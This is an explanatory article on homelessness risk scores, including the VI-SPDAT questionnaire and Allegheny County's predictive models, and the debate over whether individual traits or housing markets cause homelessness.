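# Demographic and health predictors in homelessness risk scores, and the dispute over what causes homelessness

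## What homelessness risk scores are and what they predict

A homelessness risk score is a number used to rank people by their estimated chance of a stated outcome, such as entering a shelter within the next year. Governments and charities in the United States, Canada and England use these scores to decide who gets scarce housing or prevention money first. Some scores come from a short interview, and others come from a statistical model applied to administrative data, the records that agencies keep to run their services, such as shelter stays, medical claims and jail bookings.

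Both kinds of tool use facts about an individual, such as age, illness, addiction, arrests and earlier homelessness. Critics object that this treats individual traits as the causes of homelessness, when research attributes it to rents and housing shortages. People who build the models answer that a predictor (any information that helps estimate the chance of an outcome) need not be a cause. A third group holds that illness, addiction and poverty are causes too. Judging this dispute requires knowing what the scores predict, which varies between tools more than their shared name suggests.

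### Who counts as homeless

Homeless people include those who sleep outdoors or in other places not meant for living in, those in shelters, and those who stay with friends or relatives because they have no home of their own. Agencies have records of people in the first two groups if a shelter or outreach worker has met them, but mostly have no record of the third group. The Canadian edition of OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2015), a questionnaire, lists couch surfing among the places where a person may sleep, but the American edition does not.

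A model can only predict recorded outcomes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, officials define "any homelessness" as a shelter stay or a contact with street outreach workers. Someone who leaves a shelter to sleep on a cousin's floor looks the same in that data as someone who has found an apartment. Jacqueline Thompson, who runs a charity for low-income families in London, Ontario, made the same complaint about her city's tool to Global News in 2023, after a mother showed her a photograph of a living room lined with children's sleeping bags. Many people also live in informal arrangements just before they enter a shelter. LAist's *This LA County program can prevent homelessness* cites a 2023 survey in which 49% of homeless Californians had held no lease in the months before they became homeless, and had instead been sharing costs as roommates or living somewhere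 free.

### How coordinated entry works, and why agencies ration help

Since 2012 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required the communities it funds to run coordinated entry, a shared process for assessing homeless people and ranking them for housing. HUD let the communities choose their own assessment tool (Moses and Oliva, 2022, *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward*).

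The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020) describes how Allegheny County allocates the two main types of housing support that homeless people wait for. A person phones or visits an intake office. Staff confirm that the person is homeless, check whether they might qualify for places set aside for veterans, young adults, families or people fleeing violence, and obtain a score that helps determine their place on a waiting list. When a unit falls vacant, a coordinator contacts the person at the top of the list, checks that they are still homeless and refers them to the housing provider. The two types of support are rapid rehousing, which combines rental assistance with help finding a home, and supportive housing, which is subsidised long-term housing with health or social services. Tenants in supportive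 housing can stay as long as they pay their share of the rent and keep to the lease.

Few units open up because tenants can stay. Of the county's 729 supportive units for single people, 152 turned over in 2019. About 800 units opened up that year across all its longer-term programmes, and staff assessed more than 2,000 eligible households, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Between January 2020 and January 2025, the county's supportive housing beds fell from 1,810 to 1,167 and its rapid rehousing beds from 939 to 497. A better score changes who gets a unit without increasing the number of units, although county officials hope the scores will help document the unmet need.

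Federal policy may make the shortage worse. In September 2026 an appeals court lifted a ban on changes to HUD's homelessness grants. Advocates warned that the decision put thousands of Connecticut residents at risk of homelessness (Nehme, *Many in CT could lose housing as court OKs HUD funding changes*, 2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a policy institute that opposes the changes, says in *Five Ways HUD's Continuum of Care Funding Notices Would Undermine Effective Homelessness Solutions* (2026) that HUD has repeatedly sought to take housing assistance away from 100,000 or more formerly homeless people.

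### Four outcomes under one name

Prevention programmes need to predict which people who still have somewhere to live will become homeless. Los Angeles County's model estimates who will become homeless within 18 months. It leaves out anyone recently enrolled in homelessness services, according to the California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* (2024).

Returning to homelessness after a period in housing is a separate outcome, and a tool may predict it well for one group and badly for another. Moses and Oliva note that one study of the main American questionnaire found that its youth version predicted returns, while a study of single adults found the opposite.

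Other tools predict long stays. *Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches to Prediction of Chronic Homelessness* (VanBerlo, Ross and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool in London, Ontario, that estimates whether a shelter user will be chronically homeless in six months, meaning that they will have spent at least 180 days of the preceding year in shelters. The American definition of chronic homelessness is narrower because it requires a disability and twelve months of homelessness, either in one stretch or across at least four episodes in three years.

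Last, a score may predict harm while a person is homeless, such as a psychiatric admission, a jail booking or death.

The best predictors can differ by outcome. Past nights in a shelter help predict who will stay long, but they are no use for assessing someone who has never entered one. A frail 70-year-old woman may have a high risk of dying on the street but almost no risk of going to jail. The choice of outcome therefore largely determines who scores highest.

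### Base rate, precision, recall and AUC

If 100 people in a group of 1,000 become homeless within a year, the base rate, or how common the outcome is in the whole group, is 10%. Suppose a tool flags the 50 people with the highest scores, and 20 of them become homeless. Its precision, the share of flagged people who become homeless, is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Its recall, the share of people who become homeless whom the tool had flagged, is 20 out of 100, or 20%. A random selection of 50 people would include about five who become homeless, so the tool finds four times as many as random selection would. It also misses 80 people who become homeless and flags 30 who do not.

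Unlike precision and recall, the area under the curve (AUC) does not change with the number of people an agency flags. Pairing each of the 100 people who became homeless with each of the 900 who did not gives 90,000 pairs. If the person who became homeless has the higher score in 67,500 of those pairs, the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures the ranking of the whole list, but housing goes to the people at the top, so precision there is often more useful.

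The London tool shows how much the choice of outcome can improve a model's apparent performance. VanBerlo and colleagues report a recall of 92% and a precision of 65%, which is remarkable for an outcome with a base rate of only 6.56%. But the outcome is measured over a year that begins six months before the prediction, so half of that year has already happened when the model runs, an advantage that models predicting a first entry into homelessness don't have.

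### The questionnaire: the VI-SPDAT

The best-known interview tool is the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT. OrgCode, a consultancy, and Community Solutions, a non-profit, released it in 2013 by merging two earlier surveys. It was free, and communities were looking for a tool that would satisfy HUD at the time. By 2015, communities in at least 39 states were using it.

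OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2015), the second American version for single adults, is a 27-question interview that usually takes less than seven minutes. The maximum score is 17 points. Being 60 or older adds one point. Housing history can add up to two points, risks such as violence, legal trouble and frequent emergency care up to four, daily life (money, activities, self-care and relationships) up to four, and health up to six. A score of 0 to 3 means no housing intervention, 4 to 7 means an assessment for rapid rehousing, and 8 or more means an assessment for supportive housing.

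A 62-year-old man who sleeps outdoors and has been homeless for 14 months would score three points. Four emergency room visits in six months, a debt to a former landlord and chronic lung disease would each add one, and the total of six would put him in the band for rapid rehousing. If he also told the interviewer that drinking once got him thrown out of an apartment and that a mental health problem did too, each answer would add a point, and the combination of physical illness, substance use and mental illness would add a third. He would then have nine points and qualify for the supportive housing assessment because of two answers that many people would rather not give a stranger.

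Several questions concern why a person lost housing. They list ill health, alcohol or drug use, disability, a relationship breakdown and abuse as possible reasons, but not a rent increase or job loss.

Allegheny County found that an interview could take up to 45 minutes and that nobody had explained how the tool's makers chose the weights. Researchers reported racial bias, and Hennepin County (2020), in Minnesota, stopped using the tool that March. In December 2020 the makers proposed, in OrgCode's *The Time Seems Right*, to phase it out over a year or two. In a later message, OrgCode said it wanted to retire the survey because communities had used it however they liked, few had moved to the improved third version, and the dispute over it had become a distraction. OrgCode agreed that the tool had not been designed with race or gender equity in mind, and said it had been advised not to use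 race or gender as a criterion because of fair housing law.

OrgCode also argued that critics had judged the VI-SPDAT as an assessment tool when it was only ever a quick triage survey. This is partly fair, since many communities did let the score decide what housing help people got. But the 2015 form has "no housing intervention" printed beside the lowest score band and a statement in its appendix that the VI-SPDAT met the federal requirement for an assessment tool, so communities had some excuse for treating it as one.

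Support for the VI-SPDAT questionnaire ended in 2022, but it remained in use. The Canadian Alliance to End Homelessness (CAEH) pointed out that no replacement covering all the same groups was ready. The *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023), from a Los Angeles project to revise the tool, found that more than one in four of about 400 American homelessness networks still reported using it. San Diego's staff instructions, *VI-SPDAT Messaging* (2025), make it the last step of triage. Santa Clara County in California updated its forms in June 2025, according to Bitfocus' *Forms & Manuals*.

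### The model: the Allegheny Housing Assessment

Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT in August 2020 with a set of models that run on records it already holds, partly to avoid asking people in a crisis about self-harm and sex for money. The first version predicted three harms but not future homelessness. Its builders had tried to include future homelessness, but those models were less accurate, and the records show only contact with homelessness services, not homelessness itself. The county has since added it because the old score ranked people by future homelessness hardly better than chance. *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), published in January by the county's Department of Human Services, describes the current design.

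County analysts began with 18,008 assessments from 2016 to mid-2024. If housing works, the high-risk people who got it will have done well, and a model trained on their outcomes might link their risk factors to low risk. So the analysts trained only on people who did not get housing, and each prediction estimates a person's risk without it. They gave extra weight to people who resembled those who did get housing. In the usual form of this method, a person who had a 75% chance of housing but did not get it counts four times.

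Each of four outcomes, all measured over the 12 months after the assessment, has its own model:

| Outcome | Base rate | Most points it can add |
|---|---|---|
| At least one psychiatric inpatient stay paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes | 12.1% | 5 |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 23.9% | 5 |
| At least one booking into the county jail | 15.6% | 5 |
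| Any shelter use or contact with street outreach | 31.6% | 15 |

The last base rate is uncertain. The 2020 builders estimated that about 85% of people who received neither rapid rehousing nor supportive housing did not reappear in the homelessness system within a year, which would imply a rate nearer 15%. The periods and counting rules differ, and neither figure includes people staying with relatives.

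For each of the four outcomes, one statistical method picks the useful predictors from the county's records, and a random forest combines the answers of many decision trees into an estimate. The homelessness model uses 22 variables on housing history, and none of the other models uses more than eight. The homelessness model has an AUC of 0.71 for homelessness and 0.55 for psychiatric admission, so a person near the top of one model's ranking may well be in the middle of another's.

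Analysts then convert each estimate to a score of up to 20, and that score to points: 5 points for a 20, 4 for 18 or 19, 3 for 15 to 17, 2 for 10 to 14, 1 for 5 to 9, and 0 for anything lower. They count the points for homelessness three times, so that outcome has half the total weight and each of the three harms has a sixth. The points add up to a total between 0 and 30. Analysts sort these totals into ten equal groups, and the group number, from 1 to 10, is the final score.

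Two hypothetical applicants illustrate the effect of the new weights. A woman scores 20 for homelessness, 12 for emergency visits, 7 for psychiatric admission and 3 for jail. These scores give her 15, 2, 1 and 0 points, a total of 18. A man scores 20 for jail, 20 for psychiatric admission, 18 for emergency visits and 4 for homelessness. He gets 14 points in total, so she ranks above him. Under the 2020 design, which had no homelessness model, he would have ranked above her on the same ladder, with 14 points to her 3. The order reversed because the county changed which outcomes it wants to prevent.

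The score is only one factor in who gets housing. A coordinator makes the referral, groups such as veterans and chronically homeless people still get priority, and staff can raise a case for discussion when the score looks wrong. The county uses the model for everyone with enough data on record. For the roughly 5% of people without it, staff use a shorter questionnaire that gives a comparable score.

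### Other tools, and which are still running

Los Angeles County has the most prominent model for prevention. Staff of its Homelessness Prevention Unit cold-call people whose estimated chance of becoming homeless is about one in four, and offer them cash and several months of case management. The unit was still operating in 2026, when the California Policy Lab's *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* appeared. However, about $26 million of its pilot funding came from pandemic aid that expires in 2026, according to County News. Results of a randomised trial are expected in 2027. Prevention programmes around San Francisco Bay use an assessment tool that grew out of a 2021 working group, and *Serving Highest Needs* (Klingmann and Gross, 2026) examined how equitably those programmes work.

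In 2013, researchers in New York City used a statistical model to develop a screening questionnaire for shelter entry, but it is unclear whether the city still uses it. London, Ontario, began using its long-stay model in August 2020 and was still using it in May 2023. Ottawa is developing a similar tool with Carleton University.

In England, Maidstone's council used predictive analytics to find households at risk of homelessness and offer them support. Four more councils (Barking and Dagenham, Stockport, Test Valley and Newham) then joined a randomised trial in which staff phone households flagged by a model. The aim is to reach people before the 56-day window in which councils must act to prevent homelessness (Arundel, 2025, *Can we predict and prevent homelessness?*). The trial's results were due in 2026.

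## Why the models use age, sex, income and health records

The VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire, gives points for age and illness. Allegheny County's models, which draw on a county database, have little else in common with it but also use both. This overlap is typical. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) covers 57 papers published between 1998 and 2023 and sorts the inputs of the 58 algorithms they describe into categories. All but two of the papers concern the United States or Canada, so the counts are a poor guide to the English tools.

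Of the 58 algorithms, 63.8% use individual demographics such as age, gender and education, 62.1% use health data, and 41.4% use economic data such as monthly income. These shares understate how heavily risk scores rely on such data, because not all of the algorithms are risk scores. Some match homeless people to services, and seven search the social networks of homeless young people for those best placed to spread awareness of HIV or reduce violence. That search requires data on who knows whom, and age is of little use. All 23 algorithms that predict homelessness use demographics and health data, and 18 of them use economic data. All eight that predict harms such as emergency room visits or psychiatric admissions also use demographics and health data.

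Housing inputs appear in 72.4% of the algorithms, more than demographics do, but they mostly describe the person's own past, including which shelters they used and for how long, where they lived, whether a landlord evicted them, and whether their home was safe. Moon and Guha, who object to the reliance on individual traits, had no category for local rents or vacancy rates, so their figures cannot show how many of the algorithms include either. Eviction records can reflect rising rents as well as a person's circumstances. A landlord may have evicted a tenant who could not pay a large rent increase, but the model receives only the eviction, as part of the tenant's history.

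### What Allegheny County's model had to choose from

Allegheny County's analysts started with 796 candidate inputs in seven categories, and a statistical method called LASSO chose among them separately for each of the four outcomes. These are the counts that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives in its 2026 report:

| Category | Candidate inputs | Kept in the homelessness model | Kept in each of the other three models |
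|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and homelessness services | 51 | 22 | 5 to 8 |
| Criminal charges and jail | 246 | 41 | 19 to 67 |
| Mental health and addiction treatment | 316 | 49 | 39 to 60 |
| Physical health | 54 | 6 | 9 to 13 |
| Child welfare | 72 | 11 | 2 to 7 |
| Benefits | 27 | 3 | 3 to 7 |
| Demographics | 30 | 29 | 25 to 27 |

Ordinary regression gives every input a weight, however tiny. LASSO is a form of regression with a penalty equal to the sum of the sizes of all the weights, ignoring plus and minus signs, multiplied by a constant called λ (lambda). It chooses the weights that make the prediction error plus the penalty as small as possible, so an input keeps a weight only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

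The effect is easiest to see in a linear model whose inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, where LASSO moves every weight towards zero by λ and stops at zero. If λ is 0.05, a weight of 0.40 becomes 0.35, while a weight of 0.03 becomes 0 and the input drops out. A larger λ drops more inputs. When the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the county's first version in 2020, it tried 100 values of λ and kept the one with the highest average AUC in repeated tests on held-back parts of the training data.

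For the 2026 homelessness model, LASSO kept 161 of the 796 candidate inputs, about one in five, but 29 of the 30 demographic ones. These counts do not show that demographics matter most. Many candidates in the larger categories are probably near copies of one another. The 2020 list, for example, recorded the same kind of event over the last year, the last two years, the last three years and ever. When several inputs carry almost the same information, LASSO tends to keep one or two and drop the rest. Sex, education and ethnicity overlap much less, so it keeps more of them. The 30 demographic inputs also cover only six facts (age, year of birth, sex, race, ethnicity and education), so most of them are presumably yes-or-no categories such as age bands. LASSO only selects inputs for the random forest that makes the final estimate, and the random forest may hardly use some of them.

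Sex is a useful predictor. Among people assessed in the county, 38% of men and 26% of women used a shelter or met an outreach worker in the following year. A model without sex as an input could capture that difference only through other inputs, such as jail records.

The county's list contains no income figure. The nearest substitute is enrolment in benefits: Medicaid, Supplemental Security Income (monthly payments to poor people who are old or disabled) and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF, cash aid for poor families). Only three of the 27 benefits inputs remained in the homelessness model, probably because nearly everyone who asks the county for housing is poor. The Centre for Social Data Analytics found in 2020 that more than 90% of people in the county's homelessness system were on Medicaid or had no insurance. Poverty may be a large part of why they are there, but it does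 little to distinguish one person's risk from another's.

The 2020 list included seven inputs on the poverty rate of a person's ZIP code, a category the 2026 list doesn't have. The 2026 list includes race and ethnicity, whereas the builders of the first version said that race was "never used as a predictor". Neither list has a category for rents, vacancies or landlords. The 51 housing inputs in the 2026 list cover past shelter stays, street outreach, prevention services, rapid rehousing and supportive housing, which are all services that an agency gave to a particular person.

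### The records that agencies already hold

The simplest reason for these choices is convenience. Allegheny County already had a warehouse that joined its records on jail, courts, child welfare, behavioural health and homelessness services. Adding an input from the warehouse takes almost no work, while adding one from outside means finding the data, getting permission to use it and matching it to people.

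The records are convenient, but they cover only what the agency runs or pays for. The county's health data in 2020 came from care that Medicaid or the county had funded. A woman with insurance through an employer could have spent a month in a psychiatric ward without the stay appearing in the model's data. Few homeless people in the county have such insurance, so this gap is small there, but it would be much larger in a model that scored every resident. When the county consulted the public, people also worried that its data on homeless people was inaccurate or incomplete. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023), the county responded with quality checks and the shorter questionnaire for people with too little data on record.

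Agencies use these records mainly because they help predict homelessness. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, built models for a different group in Allegheny County, tenants whose landlords had recently gone to court to evict them. They wanted to identify the 100 tenants each month most likely to use homelessness services within a year. They generated about 7,000 inputs from county records and court files, including race, gender, age and the rent each tenant owed. They counted most kinds of event over seven periods, from three months to five years.

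Past homelessness and mental health crises were the best predictors. Among the tenants the model scored in September 2021, the 100 ranked highest were 31 times as likely as the others to have been homeless before, and 100 times as likely to have had a mental health crisis in the previous three years. When Vajiac and colleagues ranked tenants only by how recently they had been homeless, 15 of the top 100 went on to use homelessness services, compared with 20 for the best models and about two for 100 tenants chosen at random.

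The available records are most useful for predicting homelessness among people whom agencies already know. About half of the tenants who became homeless had never been homeless before, and the most useful input is blank for them. The model identified 55% of the tenants who became homeless and had a history of homelessness, but only 4% of those without one. Other data might help identify more of the people who become homeless for the first time, and Vajiac and colleagues were looking for some.

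### What reviews of individual risk factors find

The same traits also appear in research unrelated to scoring. The broadest review, *Individual-Level Predictors for Becoming Homeless and Exiting Homelessness* (Nilsson, Nordentoft and Hjorthøj, 2019), pooled 116 studies from high-income countries, most of them American, and reports odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of an event among people with a trait divided by the odds among people without it. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not.

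| Trait or event | Odds ratio for becoming homeless | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time in foster care | 3.7 | 1.9 to 7.3 |
| Past imprisonment | 3.6 | 1.3 to 10.4 |
| Past suicide attempt | 3.6 | 2.1 to 6.3 |
| Running away from home in youth | 3.3 | 2.3 to 4.8 |
| Physical abuse in childhood | 2.9 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| Drug use problem | 2.9 | 1.5 to 5.1 |
| Unemployment | 2.6 | 1.8 to 3.7 |
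| Psychotic disorder | 2.1 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| Male sex | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| Low education | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.6 |

These are sizeable effects, but homelessness remains rare even among people with a strong risk factor. If 1% of people without a drug problem become homeless in a year, an odds ratio of 2.9 implies that about 2.8% of people with one do. This is why model builders combine hundreds of inputs instead of relying on one or two strong ones.

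Nilsson and colleagues advise readers, with good reason, to treat the pooled figures as signs of raised risk rather than precise estimates. In most of the analyses, chance explained less than a tenth of the variation between studies, so the studies were probably measuring different things. Some compared homeless people with the general population and others with psychiatric patients, veterans or people who use drugs. Only 22 of the 116 studies followed people over time. The rest compared homeless and housed people at one point or looked back, which makes it harder to know whether the illness or the homelessness came first. Nilsson and colleagues left out many factors whose timing was unclear, but they accept that this did not remove the problem.

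When the analysis included only the 24 studies with the lowest risk of bias, the odds ratio for drug problems rose to 3.6 and the one for foster care barely changed. Imprisonment, unemployment and low education no longer had a statistically significant link with homelessness. The evidence for health and childhood history as predictors is therefore stronger than the evidence for criminal records and schooling, even though administrative data often include the latter two.

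Nearly every model uses age, yet the pooled studies showed no clear link between age and becoming homeless. In the low-bias studies, younger people had somewhat higher odds of becoming homeless (odds ratio 1.5). The unclear link may be partly because age predicts different outcomes in opposite directions. The VI-SPDAT adds a point at 60 because older people are more likely to come to harm on the street, but younger people could still be more likely to end up there. A random forest can also combine age with other facts, so that a jail record, for instance, counts differently at 22 and at 55. An average over all the studies would hide both patterns.

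Leaving homelessness has its own predictors. In 18 studies that followed homeless people, women had higher odds of leaving than men (odds ratio 1.5), and people with a partner had higher odds than single people (1.7). The odds were lower for people with a psychotic disorder (0.4) or a drug problem (0.7). A history of imprisonment was associated with higher odds of becoming homeless in the full set of studies, but had no clear link with leaving.

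Nilsson and colleagues deliberately left income and poverty out of their review because these are so closely tied to homelessness, and they wanted to find risk factors besides the obvious one of being unable to afford a home. They also did not examine structural factors such as rents, which they describe as tremendously important. The review can therefore support a claim that people with drug problems face a higher risk of homelessness than people without them, but not a claim that drug problems matter more than rents.

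### What a strong predictor may be picking up

New York City's *Predicting Homelessness For Better Prevention* describes a model that city staff built with New York University's Furman Center, a housing research institute. They linked benefit records from 2006 onwards to data on shelter applications, housing court cases, buildings and neighbourhoods, and used the data up to 2013 to predict which families would apply for shelter in 2014. Five of the ten strongest predictors for an individual concerned cash assistance: ever receiving TANF, applying for public assistance, being on it, being refused it, and losing some of it as a sanction.

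The city's researchers say this link does not show that cash assistance causes homelessness. Nearly all homeless families in the city enrol in some kind of assistance when they arrive at a shelter. The model used only earlier years' data, so enrolment on arrival in 2014 could not be used to predict that arrival. But a family that entered a shelter in 2010 would probably have enrolled then, and families who have been in a shelter before are more likely to come back. The benefit record would then partly reflect the earlier shelter stay. It also indicates that a family is poor, and poverty is itself a risk factor. The model can use the link to rank families whether or not it is causal.

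Vajiac and colleagues found that one of their strongest early predictors was whether a tenant's age had been estimated to fill a gap in the records. The county's system overwrote the age field whenever someone dealt with a programme that recorded it, so a properly recorded age could mean that the person had gone to a service after the date of the prediction. The model was mistakenly using information from the future and would have failed in real use. New York's benefit records are a legitimate input because the city has them when it makes the prediction. In both cases, though, the predictor was strong partly because of how offices keep their files.

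### Why rents and landlords are missing

An agency usually works in a single housing market. If Allegheny County added its vacancy rate to the data, everyone assessed on the same day would have the same value, so the rate could not help rank them. People who are already homeless also have no current rent or landlord to record.

This is only a partial explanation. Rents differ between neighbourhoods and change over time, so a model trained on assessments from 2016 to 2024 could in principle learn from both kinds of variation. Prevention models score people who still have a home, so they could also use the home's rent and owner as predictors.

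The bigger obstacle is that few places have linked housing data to individual people. *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues, 2024) lists the difficulties. Few American municipalities track which homes are rentals. Rent data from listing companies such as Zillow is reliable only for whole ZIP codes. Census figures describe blocks or larger areas, and many are five-year averages. Tax records name each building's owner, but one landlord may hold dozens of buildings through separate companies, which makes the common ownership hard to see.

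In St. Louis, a partnership of researchers, service providers and a technology company joined these records. They matched owners' names and mailing addresses across tax files and linked them to eviction cases and neighbourhood data, including typical rents. Mashiat and colleagues then predicted which rental properties would have an eviction filing in the next three months. Their best-known setup had an AUC of 0.76 with only a property's eviction history. Neighbourhood data raised it to 0.84, and facts about the owner raised it to 0.89. Those facts included whether the owner was a company, lived out of state or had used one of the lawyers who file the most evictions.

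The outcome was an eviction filing at a building, and many evicted tenants never enter a shelter. But New York's model did predict shelter applications, and the researchers again found that adding data on buildings and neighbourhoods to individual records improved the predictions. This held for families with and without a history of homelessness. Housing code violations, repairs ordered by the city, lawsuits against the owner, and earlier shelter applications from the same building or nearby were among the strongest signs that someone in a building would apply to a shelter. Much of this information is public, so an agency that leaves it out cannot always say it was unavailable. The city's researchers could not tell whether certain buildings attract families who are already vulnerable, for example through low rents, or whether something about the buildings pushes families out.

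## Three positions on what the predictors show

A risk score ranks families the same way whether living in a building causes tenants to enter shelters or the building only attracts tenants who are already in trouble. The critics, the model builders and those who see illness and addiction as causes disagree about whether this distinction should matter.

### The critics' case

Moon and Guha make the fullest case against the predictors. They draw on two other works. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, examined coordinated entry in Los Angeles in *Automating Inequality* (2018). Showkat and colleagues (2023), in *"Who Is the Right Homeless Client?"*, studied the values that researchers build into their models. The combined argument has five steps:

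1. Research has refuted the idea that individual traits and ill health are the main determinants of homelessness.
2. Most models rely on these traits anyway, because agencies already have the records.
3. Such a model describes who a person is. It contains little about what the person needs or which services have room.
4. Agencies nevertheless use the scores to decide who gets housing, and there is too little housing for everyone who needs it.
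5. Scoring therefore turns a shortage into a ranking of personal deficits, and people have to prove that they are troubled enough to deserve a home.

Moon and Guha cite interviews in which social workers told Karusala and colleagues (2019) that their database listed one person for each family, so they struggled to justify giving a family an apartment with several bedrooms. Citing Eubanks, Moon and Guha add that a model may correctly mark someone for permanent housing but not help them if the wait lasts years. Of the 23 algorithms in their review that predict homelessness, only one used information about what help people needed or would accept. They also cite Kuo and colleagues (2023), who interviewed homeless people and frontline workers about a housing algorithm. Participants objected to the idea that clients must show they are important enough to get a home.

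These complaints would stand even if the scores were accurate, but some of them apply to any form of rationing. Housing was also scarce before coordinated entry, when many services helped whoever came first. Moon and Guha would like assessments to record people's strengths, such as relatives who can help, and to stop producing a single score. A coordinator with one vacant apartment would still have to choose among many applicants. If having supportive relatives lowers an applicant's priority, the assessment is again ranking people by what they lack. If it raises their priority, housing goes to people who already have more support.

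### Whether research has refuted the individual view

The first step makes the broadest claim and is the weakest. Moon and Guha write that research has "long-refuted" the assumption that individual and health factors are the main determinants of homelessness, but none of the three works they cite supports so strong a claim.

Roades and Calsyn (1994), in *Predictors of past and current homelessness*, studied people living in St. Louis shelters. They used regression to predict how long ago each person had first become homeless and how long the current episode had lasted. Their predictors included education, income, marital status, childhood placement, psychiatric hospitalisation and current functioning. The causes they hypothesised (lack of education and income, social isolation and psychiatric illness) explained only a small part of the variation in either outcome.

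That is weak evidence against the individual view. Everyone in the sample was already homeless, so the study cannot show why these people lost their homes and others did not. It covered one city and had no data on rents, and the unexplained variation could come from luck or poor measurement as easily as from the housing market. The strongest predictor was age, one of the individual traits whose use Moon and Guha criticise. That result partly reflects the fact that a 60-year-old has had many more years than a 25-year-old in which to first become homeless. *New Perspectives on Community level Determinants of Homelessness* lists the St. Louis study among those that treated homelessness as a result of individual factors.

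Fischer and Breakey's 1991 review, *The Epidemiology of Alcohol, Drug, and Mental Disorders among Homeless Persons*, found higher rates of these disorders in homeless groups, along with extreme poverty, isolation and more contact with the correctional system. Someone arguing that the disorders cause homelessness could cite these rates as support. But the rates do not prove it, because homelessness can also bring the disorders on.

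In their 2010 article, Nooe and Patterson call the division between individual and structural causes artificial. They present homelessness as the result of interactions between structural factors (poverty, rents and benefit cuts) and individual ones (illness, addiction and abuse). Their account contradicts the view that individual traits alone cause homelessness, but it does not show that those traits matter less than rents. Elsewhere in their review, Moon and Guha cite the same article for the view that individual, community and societal factors combine to cause homelessness.

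More recent reviews also include individual factors. Falvo and Jadidzadeh (2024), writing for the Canadian government, sort the causes into structural factors, systems failures (such as a hospital discharging a patient who has nowhere to go) and individual-level risk factors. *Forty Years of Research on Predictors of Homelessness* lists mental illness and substance use among the contributors, alongside poverty and unemployment.

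The critics could replace their first premise with a weaker one, that individual factors do not explain homelessness by themselves. Their objection to rationing would still hold, but their charge that the models use the wrong predictors would hold only if they could show that individual traits are poor predictors or that using them does harm. Studies comparing places with different rents give better support for the original premise, but none of the three works is such a study.

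### The model builders' case

Model builders do not have to deny that rents matter. Their argument is about what a decision requires:

1. An agency with too little help for everyone must choose whom to offer it to.
2. To choose well, it needs to estimate what will happen to each person without help, and that is a forecast.
3. A predictor can improve a forecast without causing the outcome.
4. The agency can therefore use individual predictors without a theory of what causes homelessness, and using them does not commit it to one.

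The best-known version of this reasoning comes from *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015), which compares two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which is worthwhile only if dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds must decide whether to carry an umbrella. They need to know only how likely rain is, which they can judge from the clouds without knowing any meteorology.

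In symbols, let *x* be the decision, *y* the weather and π the payoff, meaning how well things turn out for the person deciding. A small change in *x* changes the payoff by

dπ/d*x* = ∂π/∂*x* + (∂π/∂*y*)(∂*y*/∂*x*)

The first term is the direct value of the action when the weather stays the same. For an umbrella, this value is positive in rain and slightly negative in sunshine, so the person needs a forecast of *y*. The second term is the value of changing the weather, which is zero for an umbrella and is the only reason to do a rain dance.

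Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. The benefits come only after a painful recovery, so a patient who will die within months gains little from the operation. Predicting which patients will die soon helps decide who should have surgery, even if nobody knows why the predictors work.

The umbrella analogy fits housing less well than it fits surgery. An umbrella has no effect on rain, but an apartment has a large effect on whether its tenant is homeless, so the second term is not zero. The agency therefore needs to estimate the causal effect of its help, though not the effects of age, addiction or rent. A month's rent might keep someone with a 30% chance of homelessness housed but be too little to help someone with a 60% chance. The builders' third step is sound, but their second leaves out the effect of the help, which is half of what the agency needs to know.

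New York City's researchers state that their project does not try to evaluate the causal drivers of homelessness, but they are careless about the causal question of who benefits from help. They write that predictive targeting can help programmes find the people "most likely to benefit from assistance". Their evidence is that the families the model flags apply for shelter more often than current recipients of prevention help would have done without it. This shows that the flagged families are at higher risk, but not that they would gain more from the help.

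The UK government's *Review of models of homelessness* (2019) matches each type of model to a purpose. For comparing policies, it favours simulations, chiefly one by Bramley and colleagues. That simulation uses past surveys to estimate how households respond to changes in house prices, employment or the supply of social housing, then applies those responses to projected changes under each policy. Risk models are used for the narrower purpose of finding households to help before a crisis. The review states that machine-learning models cannot estimate causal relationships. This is true of ordinary risk scores but too sweeping for newer methods designed to estimate the effects of a treatment. The review also warns that a risk model may lose accuracy when policy or the economy changes, because it reflects the conditions in which its data were collected.

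Even these reviewers have trouble keeping the distinction. They describe New York's earlier screening questionnaire as predicting shelter entry from "a set of causal factors". The regression behind it estimates how many times higher or lower the rate of shelter entry is for those with each trait, but it cannot separate a cause from something that merely accompanies one. If specialists writing about the limits of these models make this mistake, a caseworker who sees "substance misuse" beside a high score may well make it too.

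Two English models in the same review weaken the critics' claim that scores describe only who a person is. Bristol's model first looked for financial trouble, such as a coming cut in benefits or a housing benefit payment that did not cover the rent, then added weight for mental health problems, domestic violence, substance misuse or a childhood in care. Newcastle's model used benefit, rent and council tax records for more than 33,000 households, along with expected inflation and planned welfare reforms, to estimate who would get into difficulty. It therefore took account of how national policy would affect each household. A shortfall between benefit and rent also suggests what kind of help to offer, unlike a record of an old psychiatric admission. The review had no figures on the accuracy of Bristol's scores or on whether Newcastle's approach worked.

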